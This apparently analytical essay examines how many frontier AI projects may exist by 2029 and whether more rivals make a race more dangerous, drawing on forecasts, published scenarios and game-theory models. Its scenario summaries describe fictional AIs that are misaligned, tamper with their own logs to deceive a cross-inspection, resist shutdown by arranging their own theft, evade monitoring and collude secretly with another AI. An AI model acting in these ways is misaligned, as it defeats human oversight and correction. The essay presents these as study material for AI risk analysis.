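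Anthropic and OpenAI have had the strongest models for most of 2026, but they would be more exposed to a bust than Google or Meta. Fortune describes an earlier expectation that the two companies could always raise money from stock market listings or Middle Eastern state funds. If Google bought Anthropic in a bust, there would be one fewer project, but a purchase by Amazon would leave the count the same because Amazon doesn't have a leading model of its own. A bust could also help newcomers by leaving cheap data centres behind. *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud.

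### Predictions of how many will remain

Few people have named a number. In the interview with Patel, Amodei predicted "three, maybe four" players, as in cloud computing. He reasoned that a newcomer would need rare skills and perhaps $100 billion, and that its entry would reduce everyone's profits. He gave no date. He also runs a lab that needs investors, which gives him a reason to describe a market with few competitors and healthy margins.

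Sequoia Capital wrote that an earlier consolidation, around 2024, had left five "finalists": Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The list has held up well for American projects, since the same five remain at the end of 2026. It included no Chinese labs, and Sequoia had invested in two of the five.

FutureSearch came close to predicting that only two projects would be left. In August 2026 it expected either OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six start-ups had "anything serious", and it described Google, Meta and xAI as unable to keep up. Google was back among the top three labs by the end of September.

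FutureSearch's forecasts for the start-ups are more informative. The median date for a first frontier model, roughly one in the world's top five, is April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection AI and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. The other three start-ups have medians between 2036 and 2039. The ranges are wide, so a newcomer could still arrive in the 2020s. FutureSearch gives Safe Superintelligence a 10 percent chance by November 2027, and Reflection AI and Thinking Machines each a 10 percent chance by mid-2028. If the chances rise steadily between those dates and the medians, each of the three has roughly a 30 percent chance by the end of 2029. The expected number of newcomers from these three is therefore nearly one, although a newcomer might replace an existing project in the top five.

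Past forecasts of concentration are a reason for some caution. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4.

### A range for the end of 2029

Three to six projects is a reasonable range for the end of 2029, using the response test and counting the Chinese labs as one rival. As a rough judgement, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have an 85 percent chance of still affecting the others' plans, Meta and SpaceXAI 50 percent each, the Chinese labs 80 percent, and a single newcomer (which could be Microsoft or Amazon) 50 percent. These figures give an expected count of just under five. If they were independent, the chance of three to six would be about 90 percent, but a bust or a breakthrough would affect several projects at once, so something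 like 75 percent is more realistic.

Automated research is the most plausible way for the field to shrink to two projects. If two labs got it working and kept the resulting models to themselves, their lead of a few months could grow too large for anyone else to close. An early sign would be the leaders withholding their best models for a year or more while their rivals kept progressing at their old pace. A bust could also leave only two projects, but only if Meta and SpaceXAI gave up, a company with its own frontier project bought one of the leaders, and the Chinese labs fell too far behind to matter. Governments could also reduce the field to two by merging projects.

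For the count to go above six, training would probably have to become much cheaper, or someone would have to keep publishing the weights of models close to the frontier. Even without any new companies, the count would reach nine if Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba caught up and the American labs began to plan around each of them separately.

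## How do scenarios with two leading projects differ from scenarios with several?

Three to six projects may still matter at the end of 2029, but the best-known written scenario of an AI race has only two. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), one American company leads and one Chinese company chases it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has since published a scenario with four leading companies, as well as two policy proposals that involve several. A scenario is an argument with its steps written out, so a reader can look for the steps that would change with more projects. It isn't evidence about the future, because its events are invented.

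### One front-runner

The leading company in *AI 2027* is the fictional OpenBrain, and the other American companies are three to nine months behind. The Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. The Chinese government then merges other companies' researchers into a group led by DeepCent, and in early 2027 its agents steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. By the autumn, DeepCent is two months behind.

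OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The evidence is inconclusive, and a pause of more than two months could give China the lead. In one ending the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other it stops, and the government transfers the computing power of other American companies to OpenBrain, which gives OpenBrain time to build a safer model without losing to DeepCent.

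Both endings depend on the size of the lead. If OpenBrain had led by nine months, the committee could have paused with little to fear from China, but without a lead, even a short pause would have put OpenBrain behind. The trailing American companies have almost no effect on the decision and matter mainly because they own chips that the government can take.

*AI 2027* has a single fictional front-runner, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real company. Its authors also expected the gaps between labs to widen once AI did much of the research. In the scenario, OpenBrain's model of early 2027 triples the speed of its algorithmic progress. If a rival gets an equally good model a month later, OpenBrain has already used that month to make as much algorithmic progress as it previously made in three. A lead can grow this way even if the front-runner has little more hardware than its rivals. In the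 AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, the two or three largest developers each have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute.

One reader objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and would probably stay close, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal some of what remains secret. OpenAI had once been clearly ahead but had already lost that lead. A co-author of the scenario agreed that the race was closer than expected, but still thought it reasonable to guess that one company would lead by a couple of months in a few years.

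The reader looks right so far, since the order of the leading labs changed several times in 2026. But the paper's argument is about what happens after AI takes over most of the research, and a close race before then doesn't refute it.

### Three American companies a month apart

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which the race is closer. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both one month behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind until China steals one of OpenBrain's models.

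Each American company believes it can't slow down without its domestic competitors passing it. Elaris shows limited restraint by keeping its models' reasoning in readable text, and it falls behind. Its two rivals let their models reason in internal numbers, which makes the models more capable but harder to monitor. Elaris switches to this method only after NeuroMorph's research on detecting deception makes it look safe enough. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4 to 9 percent after one of its models causes four deaths in a hospital, while OpenBrain, in the lead, stays at 3 percent. The two followers are more careful than OpenBrain, but this doesn't slow OpenBrain down, and they start to discuss a merger so that they can beat it.

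The extra companies matter more because one company's model can inspect another's. When a leaked memo reveals the concerns about Agent-4, the US president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Each receives the other's memory and logs, and over a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design. Elara-3 becomes confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own logs, and it draws attention to anything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. Officials remain unsure, but they judge that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain has no equally capable outside model to use and must rely on its own older ones.

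The United States also loses less by shutting Agent-4 down, because it still has a strong model in Elara-3. The government then sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which puts 20 percent of its compute into making AI safe. In *AI 2027*, compute moves the other way, from the followers to the front-runner. With several strong companies, a government can choose which one to build on, though in this case the shutdown leaves the United States behind China for a while.

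Agent-4 has prepared for its shutdown by letting Chinese hackers steal it. It forms an alliance with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned, and later publishes its own weights and persuades more than a dozen governments to run it. Eventually the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone and get three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts, and the three AIs design a fourth to enforce the agreement.

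This kind of bargain requires only one misaligned AI in each country, and *AI 2027* also has an ending in which AIs from the two countries agree to build an enforcer. Veld was surprised by how similar his ending turned out. The additional American companies matter because one of them produces an aligned model strong enough to negotiate.

The happier ending only weakly supports having more projects, because Veld changed other things too. In his scenario, Agent-4 resists its shutdown, alignment is slightly easier, the US government is more competent, and AIs are better at persuasion. He also gave little weight to the extra pressure of a closer race, reasoning that OpenBrain was already spending only 3 percent of its compute on alignment in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo found the story a little too fast and too optimistic, and thought the United States might have kept racing.

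### More chances to succeed and to fail

Veld argues that a close race among several companies makes them less willing to slow down and leads them to release powerful models earlier to attract customers and investors. He thinks the earlier releases are probably good for safety, because the public and the government find out sooner what AI can do. In his scenario, job losses and the hospital deaths prepare the public and the government to act on the leaked memo.

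His third effect is a wider variety of powerful models, which makes it more likely that at least one is aligned and that at least one is misaligned. Suppose each company has an independent 30 percent chance of producing an aligned model. With two companies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent, and the chance that at least one fails is 91 percent. With four, those chances rise to 76 percent and more than 99 percent.

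Whether four projects are better than two then depends on whether one aligned model can protect people from the misaligned ones. According to Veld, an aligned model has human support and doesn't need to keep up a false story about itself, but a misaligned one can break laws without asking permission and attack wherever attack is easier than defence, as it may be with biological weapons.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because labs hire from each other and use similar training methods, so they could all make the same mistake. If they always succeeded or failed together, going from two labs to four would change neither probability.

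A reader of Veld's scenario argued that the story should depend on which real company leads. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta have behaved differently in the past, so a race among the five has at least five versions, and more if second and third place matter. A scenario led by a fictional company with average habits leaves out these differences.

### Several companies under one set of rules

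The AI Futures Project's policy proposals from the summer of 2026 assume that several companies will continue developing frontier AI, and discuss how governments could restrain all of them. *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, covers American companies. Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than companies could, so that safety work can keep up.

One of its options is a legal limit on how much risk a company may take. In a worked example, if nobody slows down, AI progresses from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that AI takes over. The authors suppose that regulation could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Assuming three frontier companies, each could then take a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. Three is an assumption for the arithmetic, not a forecast,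 although Gan also uses it in his calibrated model.

If the country accepts a fixed amount of risk, each additional company means a stricter limit for all the others, at least if every company could cause the disaster on its own. Existing companies would then have a new reason to want newcomers kept out. For example, a 40 percent chance of disaster corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51, because e^(−0.51) is about 0.6. Dividing 0.51 among three companies and 18 months gives a limit of 0.95 percent per company per month. The limit would be 1.4 percent with two companies and just under 0.5 percent with six.

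Under this proposal, outsiders do most of the inspection. Independent assessors get the same access as employees and estimate each company's risk, and the government combines their estimates using the same weights for every company. The proposal also lists representatives of rival companies as possible auditors. It warns that a government could abuse risk estimates to punish a company it dislikes, because they depend on judgement. A limit on how companies use their compute would be harder to abuse because it applies to every company equally.

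*AI 2040*, which the group published in July, extends pacing to China. It is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The race becomes "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write *AI 2040*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train models in data centres that both governments can audit, and below a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together.

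AIs from other companies and countries also watch each lab's AIs and report suspicious behaviour to people. Having several projects helps because a lab's own models may share a flaw or a loyalty that an outside model doesn't have. But in Veld's scenario, DeepCent's model, which is supposed to study the stolen Agent-4 cautiously, evades DeepCent's monitoring and makes a secret pact with Agent-4. Cross-checking therefore works only if rival AIs gain more from reporting each other than from cooperating, and nobody has shown that they would.

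### Two countries, each with several companies

An American lab at the end of 2026 is in a five-way race with four other American companies and on the American side of a two-way race with China. The same action can help in one race and hurt in the other. If Anthropic gave OpenAI its best training methods, it would weaken its own position among the five, but it might strengthen the United States against China.

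The two races also leave different amounts of time for slowing down. How long a group can wait depends on its lead over the nearest competitor that hasn't agreed to wait. The AI Futures Project's publications contain a figure for each level.

| Who slows down | Nearest competitor still racing | Time before it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | another American company | about a month |
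| All American companies | the best Chinese company | about a year |
| All companies in both countries | a secret project using hidden chips | more than ten years |

The first figure is a premise of Veld's story, but public scores at the end of 2026 suggest that it is roughly right for Anthropic and OpenAI. The second comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that Chinese labs trail by less than that, four to eight months. The paper argues that much of China's progress comes from training on American models' answers and using American algorithms, so it would slow down if the American labs stopped. If only one American company stopped, the effect on China would be much smaller, because Chinese labs could still learn from the other four. The last figure is the group's estimate, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, of how long a country would need to gain a decisive advantage with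 the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss.

All three figures are rough, but they differ so much that even large errors wouldn't change their order. A lab's managers can be right that they have no time to slow down, even though their government has about a year. Adding a sixth American company would barely change how much time the government has, but it could leave less time for a company acting alone.

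Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) concentrates on the two-way race between the United States and China. In its first scenario for that year, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and is 12 to 24 months ahead, and the few leading labs are all American. In the second, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, thanks to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and copying from American models. Anthropic argues that such a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

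The same argument applies to American labs that are a month apart, and Anthropic's first scenario still includes several such labs. A large lead over China would remove one reason for haste, but competition among American labs would remain. The lead would mainly help a government that was willing to slow all its companies at once. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

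A large lead may also have mixed effects on the chance of an agreement. Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety would go best if the United States were far ahead. In *AI 2040*, China accepts a deal partly because it is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But the further ahead the United States is, the more it gives up by agreeing to a tie. *AI 2040* avoids this problem by assuming that the United States makes only wise decisions, though it tries to have China act as it really would.

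Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the field may become multipolar as more countries build competitive AI industries. It cites higher defence spending, closer ties between AI companies and armed forces, governments' wish to depend less on foreign technology, and doubts about whether the huge spending on frontier AI will pay off. Its paper distinguishes three races: to develop the best AI, to spread AI through the economy, and to find new uses for it. Smaller countries are better placed in the last two, and a fall in AI investment could shift attention towards them.

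The paper accepts that the United States and China are firmly ahead at the frontier, so its multipolar world could have a dozen important AI industries but only two countries with frontier projects. More countries with a stake in AI would matter for a treaty on its use, but they would hardly change the race to a new capability unless one of them funded its own frontier project. By contrast, the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists the concentration of frontier development across companies and nations among its critical uncertainties.

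### Are several rivals more stable than two?

Scholars of international relations debated a similar question during the Cold War. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two great powers are less likely to fight a major war than several are, because each knows who its rival is and watches it closely. Among several powers, a government can misjudge who will oppose it, or wait for someone else to deal with a threat. Waltz accepted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he later called overreaction a lesser evil than miscalculation.

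Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). With N powers, each can give any one rival an average of 1/(N−1) of its attention, and they thought a conflict needs a minimum amount of attention to escalate. Arms races also slow down, because a country that sees a neighbour arming can assume that some of the weapons are for use against others. More powers also make more partnerships possible, so two countries that clash on one issue may need each other on another. Deutsch and Singer conceded that multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves as members drop out, but thought bipolar systems were less stable even in the long run.

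The table shows how some of these quantities change with the number of projects. The last column is an added example that assumes each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of hiding a breakthrough.

| Projects | Pairs of rivals | Attention per rival | Chance that some rival hides a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 19% |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 27% |
| 6 | 15 | 20% | 41% |

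Deutsch and Singer's point about divided attention applies poorly to AI. A country can station its tanks on only one border at a time, but a lab that trains a better model gets ahead of all its rivals at once. A lab with five rivals therefore needs to react to whichever is closest, rather than split its response five ways. Divided attention may still calm disputes over actions aimed at one competitor, such as hiring away its staff.

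Waltz's point about watching one rival applies better to AI labs. Labs can test each other's released models but have to guess what the others use internally, and the last column of the table shows how quickly the chance of an unpleasant surprise grows with the number of rivals. His view of overreaction is harder to accept here, because a lab that overreacts to a rival speeds up or skips tests, which is what people worried about an AI race want to prevent.

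Both sides were also trying to explain war between great powers, whereas an AI disaster doesn't require the projects to fight. A race between two labs could be stable in Waltz's sense, with each watching the other perfectly and never miscalculating, and still be so fast and careless that both build something they can't control.

AI projects can realign, as in Veld's scenario, where NeuroMorph and Elaris merge against the stronger OpenBrain, much as weaker states combine against a strong one. But companies can't easily undo a merger, whereas states can leave an alliance once the threat has passed, so each merger lastingly reduces the number of projects. The two companies also merge partly to win the race, and only partly because of concerns about OpenBrain's safety.

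The biggest difference between AI labs and the states in Waltz's theory is that those states have no authority above them. That describes the United States and China fairly well, but American labs have a government that can inspect them, limit all of them at once or force them to sell their chips. Waltz's argument for two powers is therefore more relevant to the number of countries in the race than to the number of companies.

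Even a race between the two countries lacks one condition of Cold War stability, because neither can reliably deter the other from racing ahead. *AI 2040* proposes deterring such racing by giving each side the means to destroy the other's AI chips if it suspects dangerous work. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no proper procedure for settling a dispute before both sides start destroying data centres. A third country with its own frontier project would make such a procedure harder to design, since the other two might disagree about whether it had cheated and who should respond.

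## Does each project take less care when it has more rivals?

Waltz and his critics disagreed about whether more powers would mean more wars. The more immediate worry with AI is that labs will take less care when they have more rivals, so that a lab with five competitors tests its systems less thoroughly than a lab with one. Armstrong and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model simple enough to solve by hand, and several later models build on it.

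### Teams that don't know how good they are

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

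A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the team's enmity towards the other teams. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much ability matters compared with taking risks. Taking full precautions lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 10, losing one point rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions always beats a team with full precautions, however capable the careful team is.

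Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then face the same decision and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n.

If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is 0.01 × es/µ. The team wins with probability 1/n, and if it does, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is 0.01/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en). Since s can't be more than 1, teams take full precautions whenever µ is at least en. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

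With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Teams | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 67% |

In this calculation, an extra rival leaves the gain from cutting corners unchanged but reduces the loss, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

The zero risk for two teams depends on the chosen numbers. With an enmity (e) of 1, two teams have a 50 percent risk and six have 83 percent. The formula contains n and e only as a product, so doubling the number of teams raises the risk as much as doubling their enmity. Six teams with an enmity of 0.25 face the same risk as three teams with an enmity of 0.5. Real newcomers could change both numbers. A Chinese lab that caught up with the American leaders would add a rival, probably one they would especially dislike losing to.

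### When more teams lower the risk

Labs at the end of 2026 are closer to a second version of the model, in which each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. In equilibrium a team chooses a safety level of s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), or full safety if that is more than 1. Strong teams are more careful because they can take more care and still have a good chance of winning.

At any capability below the level at which it takes full precautions, a team still takes less care when it has more rivals. With e = 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.5 takes full precautions when it has one rival, but its safety level falls to 0.75 with two rivals, 0.6 with three and 0.43 with five.

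But if µ is high, the total risk can fall as teams join. In this version, the most capable team always wins, and it takes risks only if its capability, and therefore every other team's, is below e(n − 1) + 1. An extra team raises this threshold but also adds another chance that some team is above it. The table shows both effects for µ = 4 and e = 0.5.

| Teams | Capability needed for full safety | Chance that no team reaches it | Average risk in that case | Overall risk |
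|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 14% | 33% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 13% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 15% | 20% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 45% | 14% | 6.4% |

Adding a third team makes a weak winner slightly less likely. A winner below the threshold also tends to be closer to it than with two teams, and so more careful. With six teams, the threshold is so close to the maximum of 4 that quite often no team reaches it, and the overall risk is higher than with two.

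This exception disappears when ability matters less. With µ = 1, the risk rises from 56 percent with two teams to 68 percent with four and 76 percent with six. In a third version, where all capabilities are public, adding teams always raises the risk.

The exception also requires newcomers to be as likely as existing teams to be the best. That might be true of a well-funded lab founded by leading researchers, but it fits poorly when a regulator splits a lab in two, because the halves divide the original lab's talent. A newcomer known to be weak would also bring little of the benefit.

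In all three versions of the model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It models states racing for a dangerous military technology, and varies how much a small lead in performance affects who wins. When a small lead matters less, a state gains less by cutting corners, so the race is usually safer. Safety still falls as the number of states rises, but if luck matters enough, states could take full precautions even in a crowded race. Changes in the ranking of the leading AI labs in 2026 suggest that small advantages don't settle the race. If so, the tables above probably exaggerate the effect of an extra rival.

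### Racing at a loss

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability from the same range regardless of the number of teams. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead fix the industry's total resources, so each firm has less to divide between speed and safety as the number of firms grows.

Suppose the pool contains 120 units. If two firms have 60 units each and each spends 20 on speed, 80 units are left for safety across the industry. If six firms share the same pool, with 20 units each, and each spends 12 on speed, only 48 are left. These numbers are invented, but they follow the direction of the paper's result.

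In the model, the expected value of achieving AGI also turns from positive to negative when the number of firms passes a critical level, but firms race anyway. Another invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, and every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, which the paper calls doom, whoever causes it.

| Chance of doom | Value if this firm is first | Value if a rival is first | Value if nobody builds AGI |
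|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | −30 | 0 |
| 50% | −25 | −75 | 0 |

At a 20 percent chance of doom, the firm wants AGI to be built and wants to be first. The value of being first falls to zero at 40 percent. At 50 percent, the firm would rather nobody built AGI, but it still does better by being first than by letting a rival win. If more firms mean a higher chance of doom, some number of firms will push it past 40 percent.

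The critical number also determines whether extra resources for every firm raise or lower the risk of doom. Extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, but they make it more dangerous when there are many, according to an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work.

This is probably because, below the critical number, AGI is worth having, so firms put part of any extra money towards preventing a catastrophe. Above it, firms race mainly because being second is worse. When all of them get more chips, each faces rivals who could finish sooner, so being first becomes more urgent. The same increase in computing power could therefore help in a race between two firms but do harm in a race between six. Whether three to six AI labs are above or below the critical number presumably depends on the size of the prize and how bad a catastrophe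 would be for a firm, both of which are very hard to estimate.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that two players are enough for a race at a loss. In his model, whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and the leader gets its value, V. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. If the second player gets nothing from success, their expected payoffs are:

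- **Leader:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V is more than I/π. But the leader expects a net gain only if V is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", where a player deploys even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

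If π = 0.6, I = 6 and D = 60, a player deploys once V passes 10 but doesn't expect a profit until V passes 50. Doubling D to 120 raises the break-even point to 90 but leaves the deployment threshold at 10. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't delay deployment, and only widens the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss.

Tan argues that the cancellation would also occur with more than two players, since each would still suffer D no matter who deployed. He leaves the formal analysis to future work. If he is right, going from two projects to six would hardly change when they deploy, because two projects already ignore the size of the catastrophe.

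The two papers differ on this partly because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose how much to spend on safety. When there are few firms, they spend enough to make AGI worth having. In Tan's model, safety depends only on the time before deployment, and the player compares deploying now with watching a rival deploy an equally risky system. D would enter the comparison again if the alternative were for both players to wait. Tan leaves this alternative out because he is describing a race already under way, in which each side assumes its opponent will accelerate.

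That seems too strong for the labs of 2026. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in April even though its rivals hadn't agreed to wait. Delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and Anthropic could still use the model itself, but the size of the danger evidently had some influence on its decision.

### Experiments with three to five players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested group size directly, using language models as the players. Each model ran a company in a race between two to five companies. In every round it chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race ended at a random time after at least five rounds, and the leading company won a prize of 100. But the winner could then lose all its earnings, with a probability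 that depended on how often it had chosen unsafe development.

In the races with three to five players, unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players. In this game, at least, the choice of model made a much bigger difference. When the prompt gave the players no personality, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in about 25 percent of its decisions and GPT-5.4-nano in about 84 percent.

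The result is only weak evidence against the formal models. In the game, an accident ruins only the company that took the risk, so there is no shared catastrophe for a player to ignore. The players may also have misunderstood the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues compared the language models with human players, but the human data came from two-player races, so they can't show whether people take less care in a larger group.

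### More projects, more chances of a disaster

More projects could increase the danger even if each one stayed just as careful. If each has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster with n projects is 1 − 0.9^n. That is 19 percent with two projects and 47 percent with six. To bring the total for six down to 19 percent, each project would have to reduce its risk to about 3.5 percent. If competition instead made each of the six less careful and raised its risk to 15 percent, the total would be 62 percent.

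These totals depend heavily on the assumption that projects fail independently, but labs with similar methods and staff could all make the same mistake. In every column of the table, each project has a 10 percent chance of failure, but the source of that risk differs. In the middle column, there is a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw that makes every project fail, and the rest of each project's risk is independent.

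| Projects | All risk independent | About half the risk shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 23% | 10% |
| 6 | 47% | 31% | 10% |

Shared flaws make the number of projects less important, but if half the risk is shared, six projects are still about twice as dangerous as two. Uncertainty about how hard it is to make AI safe has a similar but smaller effect. If the chance of failure is equally likely to be 2 percent for every project or 18 percent for every project, the average is still 10 percent, and the chance that at least one of six projects fails falls only from 47 to 41 percent.

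A more serious objection is that some projects may never be in a position to cause a disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause one, so there is one chance of failure however many teams compete. The same would be true if the first successful project could protect everyone from later ones. Multiplying the risk across projects applies best to accidents that a lab can cause without winning the race, such as losing control of a model during testing or letting someone steal it.

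When losers as well as the winner can cause a disaster, each project may also have less reason to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race gets more dangerous as the eventual loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's. Safety then works like a public good. A state that takes precautions is the only one slowed down by them, while everyone shares the benefit, so each state is tempted to leave the precautions to others.

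But more projects don't always put more pressure on each one. In the variant of Gan's model with a fixed hazard for every lab, each new lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from, but it also shrinks their expected share of the prize compared with the value they would have anyway if they survived. With his baseline prize, the reward for being faster is greatest with three labs and falls back to the two-lab level with five, so an individual lab may slow down as the field grows. Even so, total risk rose with the number of labs in every case he calculated, from one lab to five, because the additional sources of danger outweighed any slowing down.

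### Sharing the prize to lower enmity

If less enmity can offset more teams, as the simplest model implies, then making it less painful to lose could make a crowded race safer. One way to do this is a windfall clause, a commitment by AI developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

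The winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. Firms may value this donation less than keeping the money, so the model includes a "donation enmity", d, which works like enmity towards a rival. At d = 0 a firm values the two equally, and at d = 1 the donation is as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the firms' effective enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − dτ). This is lower than e whenever d is below 1, because winners and losers get the same benefit from the donated share.

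For example, if e = 0.5, d = 0.2 and firms pledge half the prize, their effective enmity falls to 0.28. The table applies this to the case where nobody knows any firm's capability and µ = 1.

| Firms | Risk with no pledge | Risk if firms pledge half | Pledge needed for zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | none |
| 3 | 33% | 0% | 38% |
| 4 | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| 6 | 67% | 40% | 71% |

A pledge of half the prize is more than enough for three firms but not for six, so a larger field needs a more generous pledge. Bova and colleagues find that firms in a larger field are also easier to persuade to sign one. Without a pledge, a firm in a crowded race can expect little, because it will probably lose and the winner may well cause a disaster, so it gives up less by signing.

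They measure this by the highest donation enmity at which firms would still gain from pledging the entire prize. For firms that will learn each other's capabilities during the race, with µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the limit is about 0.42 with two firms and 0.71 with six. Six firms would therefore make this pledge even if they liked the chosen causes less than they liked their rivals.

Sharing the prize also matters in Tan's model, but there the follower gets a share directly. In the earlier example with D = 60, the follower would need to get 44 percent of the prize for the leader to wait as long as is best for both. As the catastrophe gets worse, the necessary share approaches half.

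Both mechanisms depend on the winner keeping its promise, and a company with the first AGI might be powerful enough to ignore a court. The windfall clause also takes effect only if every competitor has signed, which is harder to achieve with six firms than with two, even if all six would gain. Labs may also fear losing for reasons other than money. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided and given away, and suggest that it could include market share or economic power. A lab that races because it distrusts a rival's values or government would keep much of its enmity even if the rival had promised to donate all the money it made.

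## Do three to six projects move faster than two?

More rivals could make a race more dangerous by making it faster, as well as by making projects less careful. But "faster" can mean that each project works more quickly or that the first success comes sooner. Suppose two projects each have a 4 percent chance per month of reaching some capability. The first success comes after about 13 months on average. If there are six projects instead, and each works 40 percent more slowly because it will probably lose, the first success comes after about seven months on average. It would come later than with two projects only if each of the six worked at less than a third of the original speed.

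Six slower projects can beat two faster ones in this example because each has an independent chance of a breakthrough. The advantage shrinks when luck matters less. If progress depended only on a lab's computing power, six equal labs would all finish at the same time, no sooner than one of them would alone.

### Spending on a single prize

In economists' standard model of how hard people compete, N players spend money to win a prize worth V, and each player's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If every player spends x, an extra dollar raises a player's chance of winning by (N−1)/(N²x). Players stop adding money when that increase is worth only one dollar, so each spends V(N−1)/N².

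| Players | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V | 0.25V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 0.11V |
| 4 | 0.19V | 0.75V | 0.06V |
| 6 | 0.14V | 0.83V | 0.03V |

Each player spends less as rivals join, but total spending rises. The third player adds as much to the total as the fourth, fifth and sixth combined. In laboratory versions of this contest, people usually spend more than the formula predicts.

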